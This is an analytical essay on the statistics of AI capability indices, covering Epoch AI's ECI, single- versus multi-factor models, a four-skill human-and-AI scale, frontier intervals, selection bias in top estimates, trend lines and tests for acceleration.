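Data can also be missing when a developer gives outside evaluators access. Anthropic could decline METR's requests and redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are, unlike when a developer omits a benchmark from a results table without saying so.

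Access can also lead evaluators to disagree with developers in ways that public scores would never have prompted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Recovering results later

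Whether anyone can later correct the record of an AI model's capability depends mostly on whether the model itself survives. Historians can correct misreported national income decades later because governments usually can't destroy all the tax and trade records in archives. Jerven used colonial records in a similar way to reconstruct Ghana's cocoa boom.

Researchers can still measure missing scores for a model with downloadable weights, whereas economists can't go back and survey Ghana in 1900. Anyone with the hardware can run a 2023 model on a benchmark its developer left out, or on one written in 2026. The newer benchmark can't have been in the model's training data, so its result may be more trustworthy than the original scores.

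Outsiders can test a proprietary model only while its developer offers access. After that, they must rely on scores already collected or on the developer's own logs. This is a strong reason to run older proprietary models on new benchmarks before access ends, even though the results will attract little attention. These runs would also add links between old and new benchmarks.

Unreleased models are the hardest case. Some results come out in later system cards, as the dates for Mythos Preview did, and some reach evaluators such as METR. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be the nearest equivalent to opening a national archive. But a company may delete an early checkpoint that it never sold, and its evaluation logs may be useless without the software that produced them. Historians can compare published national income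 figures with archived records that officials made for other purposes, such as collecting taxes, but the developer's own tests may be the only record of an unreleased model.

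## One capability number or several

Even if developers published every score, an index that gives each model one number could still mislead, because a model's abilities can differ from subject to subject. The ECI uses the same capability value to predict a model's score on maths problems, programming tasks and visual puzzles.

### What one number assumes

Psychometricians call the assumption behind a single number local independence. Once a model's capability is known, its score on one benchmark gives no further information about its score on another. In the fit, this means multiplying separate probabilities:

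P(all scores | capability) = P(score 1 | capability) × P(score 2 | capability) × …

For example, suppose an evaluator knows that a model's capability is exactly 150, which gives it an expected score of 59% on WeirdML, the machine-learning coding test. If the model scores 70%, the evaluator should treat the extra 11 points as noise and leave the predictions for other benchmarks unchanged. If the model's capability were uncertain, the good result would raise both the capability estimate and the predictions for every other benchmark. An evaluator who knows the capability but still expects the model to do unusually well on other coding tests is rejecting the assumption that one number is enough to describe capability.

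Evaluators can test this with residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores. They divide each residual by the standard deviation the fit predicts at that score, because misses are smaller near 100%. They then correlate the residuals for each pair of benchmarks across all models tested on both. These made-up residuals, in percentage points, show a clear violation.

| | Software A | Software B | Maths A | Maths B |
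|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | +6 | +4 | −5 | −5 |
| Model 2 | +3 | +5 | −4 | −4 |
| Model 3 | −4 | −4 | +3 | +5 |
| Model 4 | −5 | −5 | +6 | +4 |

Each model's residuals add up to zero, so its single capability number is right on average. But the residuals have a correlation of 0.95 between the two software benchmarks and between the two maths benchmarks, and −0.98 between each software benchmark and each maths benchmark. A second number for each model would explain nearly all of this pattern.

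Residual correlations are harder to interpret in real tables. Each model's capability is fitted so that its residuals roughly cancel, which makes them slightly negatively correlated even when the assumption holds. With *n* equally weighted scores per model, the average correlation is −1/(*n* − 1), or −0.2 for six scores. Many pairs of benchmarks also share few models. With five shared models and no true relationship, chance alone produces a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 39% of the time. In a sparse table, it's therefore better to average residuals over all the benchmarks in a subject or all the models from one developer.

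When ten software benchmarks share a residual error, treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the intervals too narrow. Hardy and colleagues looked for shared errors among individual questions on the public leaderboard they studied. For each pair of questions, they estimated how strongly the errors were still related after the fit accounted for capability. Some errors remained related under all six arrangements of skills they tried.

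### How much one factor explains

The evidence for a single number is fairly strong. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The spread of release dates inflates these correlations, as Epoch acknowledges. Its scores for METR Time Horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. The correlations are therefore better evidence for using one number to track progress over several years than for using it to choose between two models released in the same month.

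Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of what remains, and so on. The first component explained about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. Compared with components from random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, the second was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise.

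The component analysis used only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. General progress over time presumably explains less of the variation in that narrower group, which may be why the share explained is only half, compared with the average R² of 0.81 that Ho and colleagues reported for their S-shaped curve. The analysis also filled in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, which may make the data look simpler than they are.

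Hardy and colleagues could make a more direct comparison because they had models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. They fitted six possible arrangements of skills to those answers. In the table, misfit (RMSEA) measures how badly each arrangement reproduces the correlations between questions. Prediction (AUC) is the chance that the fit assigns a higher probability of being correct to a held-out correct answer than to a held-out wrong one.

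| Arrangement of skills | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated skill per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general skill | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General skill that drives a skill for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated skills, one per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General skill plus unrelated benchmark skills | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General skill plus correlated benchmark skills | 0.04 | 0.77 |

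One general skill predicts well by itself, and adding an unrelated skill for each benchmark predicts better. Those added skills are not a major problem for the ECI, because it has one score per model on each benchmark, so a skill that matters on only one benchmark acts like noise in that benchmark's scores. Skills besides the general one are a problem when several benchmarks share them. The last row shows that adding flexibility can make predictions worse, since it has the lowest misfit but predicts much worse than one general skill alone.

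The number of skills found also depends on which tests are included. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fitted answers from 100 models to more than 34,000 questions, taken from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. It found two stable dimensions, reasoning and safety, without using benchmark labels. All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the reasoning dimension, at 0.67 to 0.97. A set with no safety tests might have produced only one dimension, and Ai2 notes that a different mix could reveal others. The plain average score ranked models on randomly held-out questions slightly better than the two-dimensional fit did.

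### Software against mathematics

In Epoch's analysis, a model's score on the second component rose with good results on benchmarks that involve carrying out tasks with a computer, such as OSWorld, and fell with good results on visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

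Epoch AI's software and maths indices, which re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in one subject, show the same pattern in ECI points. If a model has a general value of 155 and a maths value of 160, it does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general value of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models in most generations did better on software than their general values predicted. They did worse than predicted on maths, though that gap had shrunk to less than a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

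In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. Barry and Lee (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also set a maths record of 170 but trailed Fable on software by 164 to 167. Someone who used the general index to choose between them for writing code would therefore have picked the weaker model for the job. Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken both on that index, but a buyer could make the same mistake with any two models whose general scores are close.

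On a benchmark with a slope of 0.13, the six-point difference between Astra's maths and software values can turn an expected score of 50% into 69%. Six points is also about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

A subject index uses fewer scores than the general one, so gaps of two or three points could be partly luck. Epoch calculates its intervals by resampling each model's scores within the subject, and a model needs only two benchmarks to qualify. Two scores allow only three different resamples: the first score twice, the second twice, or one of each. For a model with two scores, the interval mostly reflects how much the capability estimates from those benchmarks happen to differ. The Claude pattern recurs across generations, so it is more convincing than the comparison of Astra and Fable.

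Results from other tests are partly consistent with this. GDPx has 206 tasks from 11 fields, an average of only 19 per field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. But Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the original GPT-6 Astra led Terminal-Bench v4.0, where models work by typing commands into a computer. "Software" covers a mixture of skills, so a software index also depends on which benchmarks it includes.

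### Is general capability one thing?

The Claudiness post describes the two explanations for why scores rise together as two possible worlds, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep world, improving the one underlying ability improves everything. In the contingent world, each ability needs separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability.

In the deep world, a high ECI is a good reason to expect a model to do well even on a task nobody has tested. In the contingent world, that expectation holds only for the kinds of task developers have worked on, and the model could do unexpectedly badly on a new kind.

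Epoch's post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer tasks and its models' advanced maths did not improve to match. The post suggests that a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" tests are not a fair sample.

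*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the related objection that benchmarks and models shape each other. Both the ECI and METR's time horizon showed progress speeding up in 2024. The same measurement problem could have affected both, so they may not confirm each other as is usually assumed. If developers train for whatever evaluators test, a strong first component partly reflects that effort.

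Whether capability is one number or several, a top score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

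### Human test-takers

The clearest evidence against a single capability scale comes from comparing people with AI models. Most people score almost perfectly on VPCT, which asks where a ball will land in a simple picture, while many AI models do badly. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, highly educated people from other fields scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best AI model scored 95%.

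No single scale can reproduce both results. Every benchmark's curve rises with capability, so whoever is more capable has the higher expected score on every benchmark. If people rank above a given AI model, they should beat it on GPQA, and if they rank below it, they should lose to it on VPCT. Noise can explain a small reversal between two similar AI models, but not gaps this large.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first put human groups and AI models on one scale, and said it wanted to add more dimensions to make clear that models don't exceed experts at everything. In a later one-number fit, it left out eight benchmarks that are easy for people, including VPCT. The contradiction with a single scale no longer appears in that fit because the omission removed half of the evidence for it.

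The human scores are often weak evidence themselves. The VPCT figure comes from three volunteers. For the MATH Level 5 competition problems, the Lab's "skilled generalist" is one computer science student who doesn't especially like mathematics and scored 40%. Its "domain expert" is one university student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%.

### The four-capability model

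In September 2026, the Policy Lab published a version with four skills per test-taker, counting both AI models and nine human groups as test-takers. Its equation extends the one-number curve:

expected score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) / (1 + exp(−(weighted skills − difficulty)))

weighted skills = weight 1 × skill 1 + weight 2 × skill 2 + weight 3 × skill 3 + weight 4 × skill 4

Each benchmark has its own four positive weights, which set how much each skill counts. The weights also serve as the slope, so a benchmark with large weights separates strong test-takers from weak ones sharply. Scores vary around the expected value with beta-distributed noise, as in the ECI.

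A made-up example with two skills shows what this adds. The maths benchmark gives a weight of 1.0 to science and 0.2 to agentic skill (carrying out long tasks), and the software benchmark reverses the weights. Both have a difficulty of 1.5 and no guessing.

| | Science skill | Agentic skill | Maths score | Software score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2 | 1 | 67% | 48% |
| Model Q | 1 | 2 | 48% | 67% |

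Each model wins on one benchmark, which a single number could not predict.

The drawback of using several skills is that the scores no longer determine their values. Suppose someone subtracts half of each model's agentic skill from its science skill, leaving P with 1.5 and Q with 0. To compensate, they raise the agentic weight to 0.7 on the maths benchmark and 1.1 on the software one. P's weighted total for maths is still 2.2, and every other total is also unchanged. The fit to the scores is therefore the same as before, but Q now appears to have no science skill.

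Sparse data make this worse, since the Lab must estimate four skills from only about six scores per test-taker. When the Lab fitted the model without further assumptions, different runs produced two different sets of skills.

Fariss and colleagues also estimated several quantities at once, but they knew in advance that a population series measures population and that GDP equals population times GDP per capita. No one has similarly defined which skill WeirdML measures.

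The Lab therefore added two assumptions about order. The first is a fixed rule for people: a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. This links human groups that had mostly taken different tests, since ordinary people mainly took the easy ones and experts the hard ones. The second is a weaker assumption that each release in a family of AI models, such as Claude Opus, improves on the last, and by more when more time has passed between them. The fit can depart from this second assumption when the scores contradict it.

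With both assumptions, every run produced the same four skills. The Lab named each skill after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Skill | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Biology and chemistry tests, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ |

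FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, help define different skills, which fits Epoch's finding about Claude. The last skill is more doubtful because the eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models newer than mid-2024. A recent model's value for this skill therefore comes from the assumptions, and the skill may reflect when people used these tests as much as any ability.

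The Lab compared versions using leave-one-out prediction, which calculates how probable each score is according to a fit to all the others. The method adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, so higher totals are better.

| Version | Sets of skills found | Total relative to the final version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capability | 1 | −1,000 | 33 |
| Three skills, both assumptions | 2 | −191 | 14 |
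| Four skills, human order only | 2 | −109 | 17 |
| Four skills, no ordering | 2 | −107 | 18 |
| Four skills, both assumptions | 1 | 0 | – |

The final version predicts better than a version with a single capability, by about 30 standard errors. Nearly 90% of that gain came from allowing four skills, before the Lab assumed any order. The human order alone didn't improve prediction.

The one-capability fit in this comparison had to cover people as well as AI models, including people's scores on benchmarks that are easy for them, where a single number is bound to fail. The gain therefore doesn't show that AI models alone need four numbers. A comparison using only AI models would be more relevant to the ECI, but the Lab's results don't include one.

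Even the final version has two solutions. Four of its ten runs found the same skills as the other six but placed the human groups and 18 small or old AI models differently. The human groups were on average 2.7 units lower for agentic capabilities. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, and the six-to-four split doesn't make the majority solution 60% likely, because a run's result depends partly on its starting point. Frontier models have the same values in both solutions, but how they compare with people differs. In the majority solution, the best models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence, and in the minority solution they have not.

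The assumption that new releases improve also limits what the results can show about progress. Like a compute prior, it partly determines the estimates, especially for models with few scores.

### Stating a theory of capability

The Lab's equation lets a strong skill make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version that requires every skill at once, but that fit never converged. A version in between converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse. Adding skills together may be reasonable for a science quiz, but it probably isn't for a freelance project that needs both good code and a sensible understanding of what the client wants, because excellent code doesn't make up for building the wrong product.

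Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators make a choice like this every time they report a score, usually without saying so. Treating a score as evidence of capability means assuming a theory of what capability is. Averaging scores means assuming that every question is equally informative. Item response theory drops that assumption, so two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates if they got different questions right. Other theories from education treat capability as a list of mastered skills, or as a network in which some skills depend on others.

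Jo and Wilson also argue that all of these theories assume mistakes are random and independent, an assumption about people that doesn't hold for AI models. An AI model's mistakes shift systematically with the wording of the question, the settings and the surrounding text. Since each benchmark question usually has only one wording, the effect of that wording can't be separated from the model's ability. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state and justify their choice of theory, but they don't claim that any one theory is best.

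Simple averages often work well enough, as they did for ranking models in Ai2's experiment, where the held-out questions came from the same benchmarks. The theory matters more when someone uses a score to predict performance on different work, as most readers of a capability index want to do.

### What to publish

A single number is the right choice for following the frontier over years. Over that span, models differ by tens of points, much more than the gaps between subjects, and there are too few data on older models to estimate several numbers. A single number is also the only realistic option for a model with four or five scores.

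Several numbers are better for choosing between current models, because two models a few points apart overall can easily rank in the opposite order in one subject. They are essential for any comparison with people. For a public index, it is safer to fix the subjects and their benchmarks in advance, as Epoch does for maths and software, than to publish skills inferred from a fit, because those can change when someone adds benchmarks or drops an assumption. Each subject should also have well over two benchmarks, or its values will mostly reflect which benchmarks each model was tested on.

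When readers want a single figure for current models, the publisher should state beside it how many benchmarks come from each subject and how much the figure changes when each subject is left out in turn. In September 2026, this would have shown readers that GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead became a three-point deficit on software benchmarks alone.

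## Producing an interval for each year

Before estimating capability for 2025, an analyst has to decide which models and which date the figure describes, because dozens of models come out each year and the level of capability can change on any day. GDP doesn't require this choice because it is a yearly total, so a country has one true figure for each year.

### Four yearly figures

The most obvious choice is the frontier at the end of the year, or the best model released by then. Other options are the average frontier over the year, the best model from one developer, and the typical new release. The table shows each one, calculated from the central estimates that Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026.

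| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model released by the end of the period | 142.7 | 155.1 | 162.5 |
| Best model so far, averaged over all days | 130.9 | 147.7 | 159.8 |
| Best Google DeepMind model by the end | 135.2 | 153.1 | 157.1 |
| Median new release | 122.5 | 142.1 | 152.1 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the first figure rises by 12 points and the last by 20. The first two differ by 12 points in 2024 because no model had scored above 130 until September and OpenAI didn't release o1 until 17 December. The year-end figure shows how far AI had advanced by the end of the year, while the daily average is closer to what people could use during it.

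The median depends heavily on which models Epoch tested. Its 2024 list includes several tiny coding models, the weakest of which scores 87, while no model on its 2025 list scores below 127. Part of the 20-point rise in the median therefore comes from the change in which models were tested.

All four figures cover released models only, so none of them describes the best model that exists inside a company.

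### Calculating the figures from joint draws

Each of the current ECI fit's 4,000 posterior draws contains a value for every model. The highest value among models released by the end of 2025 is that draw's estimate of the frontier on that date. The mean of these 4,000 estimates is the overall estimate, and their 5th and 95th percentiles give the 90% interval. The same method works for one developer's best model or for the median release. Growth between two years is also calculated within each draw, by subtracting the earlier year's value from the later year's, before taking the mean and percentiles.

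Four made-up draws show why the separate intervals are not enough.

| Draw | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 163 | 160 | 161 | 163 |
| 2 | 160 | 163 | 162 | 163 |
| 3 | 164 | 162 | 160 | 164 |
| 4 | 161 | 163 | 165 | 165 |
| Average | 162 | 162 | 162 | 163.75 |

Each of the three models falls as low as 160 in some draw, but the best model in each draw is never below 163, because the three are never all low at once. A reader couldn't tell this from the three separate ranges alone.

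Copying the leading model's interval is also wrong, as the 2025 figures show. GPT-5.2 Pro led that year, with an upper limit of 157.2. Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, has a central estimate of only 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. In 5% of the refits behind the table, then, Qwen3-Max was above 157.8, and so was the frontier. The upper limit for the 2025 frontier has to be at least 157.8, whatever GPT-5.2 Pro's own interval is. (The long tail is probably an artefact of resampling a small number of scores.)

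The published intervals also aren't enough to determine an interval for growth, which depends on how the models' errors are correlated. The leading model's value rose 12.4 points between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. Subtracting opposite limits of the two published intervals gives a range of 9.3 to 16.3. The 90% interval is about 9.9 to 14.9 if the two models' errors are independent, and about 11.7 to 13.1 if they always move together.

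### The leading models from 2023 to 2026

| Year | Leading model | ECI | 90% interval | Lead over the year's next-best release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 4.3 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 6.0 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | 1.8 |
| 2026 to 1 September | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 0.8 |

These bootstrap intervals predate Epoch's Bayesian revision of 4 November. o1's interval is narrow partly because its score lies between those of the two reference models. On 1 September 2025 GPT-5, a reference model, was the leader, so the same table would have put the frontier at exactly 150, with no interval.

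The last row of the table is out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, but that number can't simply be copied into the table, because a model's value can change from one fit to another. Barry and Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in mid-September. By 23 October, before the revision, Mantell and Stewart had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's new Gemini 4 Argon. A yearly series should take all its values from one fit, even if that means recalculating the old years each time.

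The leader for 2026 was also highly uncertain, because GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of Claude Fable 5. The interval for the best of the four depends on how their errors are correlated. The published table doesn't include this information, so I repeat the calculation below under three assumptions. Each model's uncertainty is treated as a normal distribution with a spread that matches its published interval.

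| Errors of the four models | Median for the best of them | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 163.6 | 161.6 to 166.0 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 163.2 | 160.5 to 165.9 |
| Always move together | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.7 |

If the errors are independent, Claude Fable 5 has only about a 42% chance of being the best of the four models, and the lower end of its interval is more than two points below that of the frontier's interval.

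### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three models are equally capable, all at 160, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, about the size of Claude Fable 5's. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 1.6 points too high on average, because choosing the highest estimate favors errors that are too high. This overstatement grows with the number of models compared and shrinks when their estimates share errors.

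| Equally capable models | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

Shared errors help only with the selection problem. If a popular benchmark overstates the capability of all ten models by three points, the top estimate is still three points too high.

The overstatement also differs from year to year. In 2024, o1 led every other model by six points, so luck almost certainly didn't decide which model ranked first. In 2026, four models were nearly level, and if their errors are independent, the top estimate could be almost two points too high. Some of the apparent growth between those years may therefore be overstatement caused by the closer scores in 2026.

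Using joint draws doesn't remove the upward bias in the highest estimate, and with flat priors it makes the bias worse. In the example with three models at 160, luck spreads the estimates apart, and the draws scatter further around them. The highest value in each draw averages 2.3 points too high, compared with 1.6 for the highest estimate. Under flat priors like those in the Epoch AI fit, a 40-point gap between two leading models is no less likely than a one-point gap, so the fit makes no correction for lucky scores.

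Under a better prior, leading models released around the same time would have similar capabilities, with the spread estimated from the data. If their true capabilities have a standard deviation of 1.9, the same as the errors, each estimate should move halfway towards the group's average.

Another option is to choose the models without looking at their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this in one of its four series, which uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The default series includes only models that beat every earlier release. This favours lucky scores, because a model that really improved but scored unluckily is left out. Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four series, so selection alone is unlikely to explain them.

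### Priors that link one release to the next

The historical model by Fariss and colleagues links each year's GDP to the year before to estimate GDP in years with no figures. The public frontier has no such gaps, because the best available model between two record-setting releases is still the earlier one. A prior over time is more useful for a release that few people tested.

Suppose a developer's first and third models are well measured, at 150 and 158, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. The second has only a couple of scores, which give an estimate of 150 with a standard deviation of 4. If capability typically changes by about 3 points between releases, the first and third models alone give an estimate of 154 for the second, with a standard deviation of 2.4. Combining the two estimates gives 153, with a standard deviation of 2. This is half the standard deviation from the second model's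 scores alone, with no new test results, which is reasonable only if this developer's models improve in fairly even steps.

AI models often improve in jumps. In the next example, the frontier estimated from scores alone is 150 for three quarters and 158 for the next three, each with a standard deviation of 2. The other columns show the estimates after adding a prior that expects a typical quarterly change of either 1 point or 4 points.

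| Quarter | From scores alone | Prior expects changes of 1 | Prior expects changes of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 151.7 | 150.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 152.2 | 150.2 |
| 3 | 150 | 153.1 | 151.2 |
| 4 | 158 | 154.9 | 156.8 |
| 5 | 158 | 155.8 | 157.8 |
| 6 | 158 | 156.3 | 158.0 |

The tighter prior turns an eight-point jump into a gradual rise, with less than two points of it in the quarter when the jump happened. The frontier also appears to start rising before the better model existed.

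From March 2023 to June 2024, the frontier in Epoch AI's table rose by 3.8 points. In September 2024, o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points in a day, and in December o1 raised it by another 6.0. A model using a prior fitted to the earlier period would have treated both jumps as mostly noise. Statisticians can reduce this problem by giving the changes a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, which makes most steps small but allows an occasional large one. However, there have been few large jumps from which to estimate their size and frequency.

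For a public index, it is better to leave time out of the fit, as Epoch does, because readers can smooth the published values later but can't easily remove smoothing already built into them.

### The two trend lines

Epoch AI fits one straight line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models, which gives the 14 and 6 points a year mentioned earlier. It uses only the 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models that set a record within their group at release. The non-reasoning group starts with GPT-4 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which Epoch counts every model as a reasoning model.

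The trend jumps as well as changing slope. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other one in September 2024, and 8.3 points above it by February 2025. Over the whole period, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the frontier rose by about 11 points a year, which matches neither line's slope.

Around each line, Epoch draws a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. It combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epoch first refits the index to 500 random resamples of the scores, then finds the record-setters and fits the line again in each one. It also measures how far the record-setters scatter around each line and describes that scatter with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails to allow for the small number of points. The chance that a model released at time *t* scores below some value *x* is then

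average over the 500 refits of T((x − a − b × t) / s)

where a and b are the starting level and slope of the line in that refit, s is the scatter around it, and T gives the share of the Student-t distribution below a given point. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

For 1 January 2027, the line gives 170 and the interval is 166.2 to 176.4. The interval extends further above the line than below it, probably because refits with an unusually small gap between the two reference models place the newest models much higher.

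The formula also omits the uncertainty in the fitted line. Thirteen points would not determine the line exactly even if the scores had no measurement error, and the uncertainty grows as the line extends past the data. The standard correction would make the scatter part of the interval about 20% wider by November 2026.

The trend line predicts the score of the next record, which can differ from the frontier on a given day. No model set a record between 9 June and 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July at 161.6 and 161.1, below the existing record of 162.5, so the fit excludes them. By 1 September the line had reached 165.2, so a yearly figure read off it that day would have been 2.7 points too high.

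### Tests for acceleration

Two straight lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so the better test is whether they predict data they weren't fitted to. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves this way, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

For the ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on releases from the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. The curve with the smallest average error ranked first. Epoch then checked how stable the ranking was by dropping one observation at a time, or a block of days for the daily series.

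Epoch ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from maths benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. Separate lines predicted best on the first three, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single line predicted best on the WeirdML index.

That is good evidence that measured progress sped up, but it is weaker than three results out of four would suggest. The ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the maths index, so those two measures overlap. All three also concentrate on programming and maths, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training may not have targeted those conditions. However, it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

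The tests can't show what shape the acceleration takes. On individual measures, several curves that keep getting steeper did almost as well as the two lines, and they imply much faster future progress. Epoch also chose the boundary between the two groups after seeing that reasoning models were better, which a forecaster in early 2024 wouldn't have known.

Ho and colleagues had earlier tried to date a change from the data alone. Their method fits two joined lines, estimates where they meet, and reports an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. On real data, it put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The second slope was 1.95 times the first, just short of the threshold.

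Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with known answers. With moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling in speed within two to three months. But when the speed had not changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in some conditions. If one case in five contains a real acceleration and the method catches all of them, only about 40% of its alarms will be real. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

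### How the forecasts have done

GPT-6 Astra was the first good check on the September trend line. The line gave 165.8 for 17 September, with an interval of 162.5 to 171.5, and Barry and Lee reported a score of 166 for the model. That was only two weeks after Epoch published the trend, although the last model in the fit had come out in June.

An older forecast did about as well over a longer period. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their own trend to October 2028. On the ECI scale, that line rises about 13 points a year and reaches roughly 165 in September 2026. They also showed that a forecast made in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have been too low for the following year. Straight-line forecasts have worked well except when the slope changed.

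Claude Fable 5.2 is harder to judge. The September line gives 167.9 for its release date, 9 November, with an upper limit of 173.9, so its score of 174 is right at the edge of the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe it as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. But the 174 comes from a later fit, which raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. If the refit also raised Claude Fable 5.2 by three points, its score on the September scale would be about 171, which is above the line but well inside the interval. Tim H also pointed out that the new method is sensitive to how it enters perfect scores, which adds doubt because the newest models are the most likely to have them. Settling the question would require refitting the old trend with the new method, using only models released before September, and checking where Claude Fable 5.2 falls.

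## Testing whether the intervals are wide enough

Epoch AI gives o1 a 90% capability interval of 140.9 to 143.7, but nobody can check it against a true value, because capability exists only as a quantity in an equation that someone chose. People can observe benchmark scores, so they can eventually check a forecast about the next record-setting model against its real score. Nearly every test of the intervals is therefore a test of predicted scores.

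### What the interval leaves out

Epoch AI's interval allows for the scatter of scores around their expected values and for uncertainty in each benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. It doesn't allow for the choice of benchmarks, contamination, developers who withhold bad results, or a curve of the wrong shape. Epoch acknowledges that the index overestimates some models when developers optimise for particular benchmarks, but it doesn't widen the intervals to account for this.

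Omitted errors don't have to be large to matter. Suppose the fit gives a model's capability estimate a standard deviation of two points but leaves out independent error of the size shown.

| Standard deviation of the omitted error | How often the "90%" interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1 point | 86% |
| 2 points | 76% |
| 4 points | 54% |

### Hiding scores and predicting them

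An analyst can remove a random tenth of the scores, refit the model and calculate a 90% interval for each removed score. About 90% of the removed scores should fall inside their intervals. If only 75% do, the intervals are too narrow, and if 99% do, they are too wide. The analyst can also check where the scores fall within their intervals. If they cluster in the middle, the intervals are too wide. If they pile up at both ends, the intervals are too narrow, and if they fall mostly on one side, the predictions are biased.

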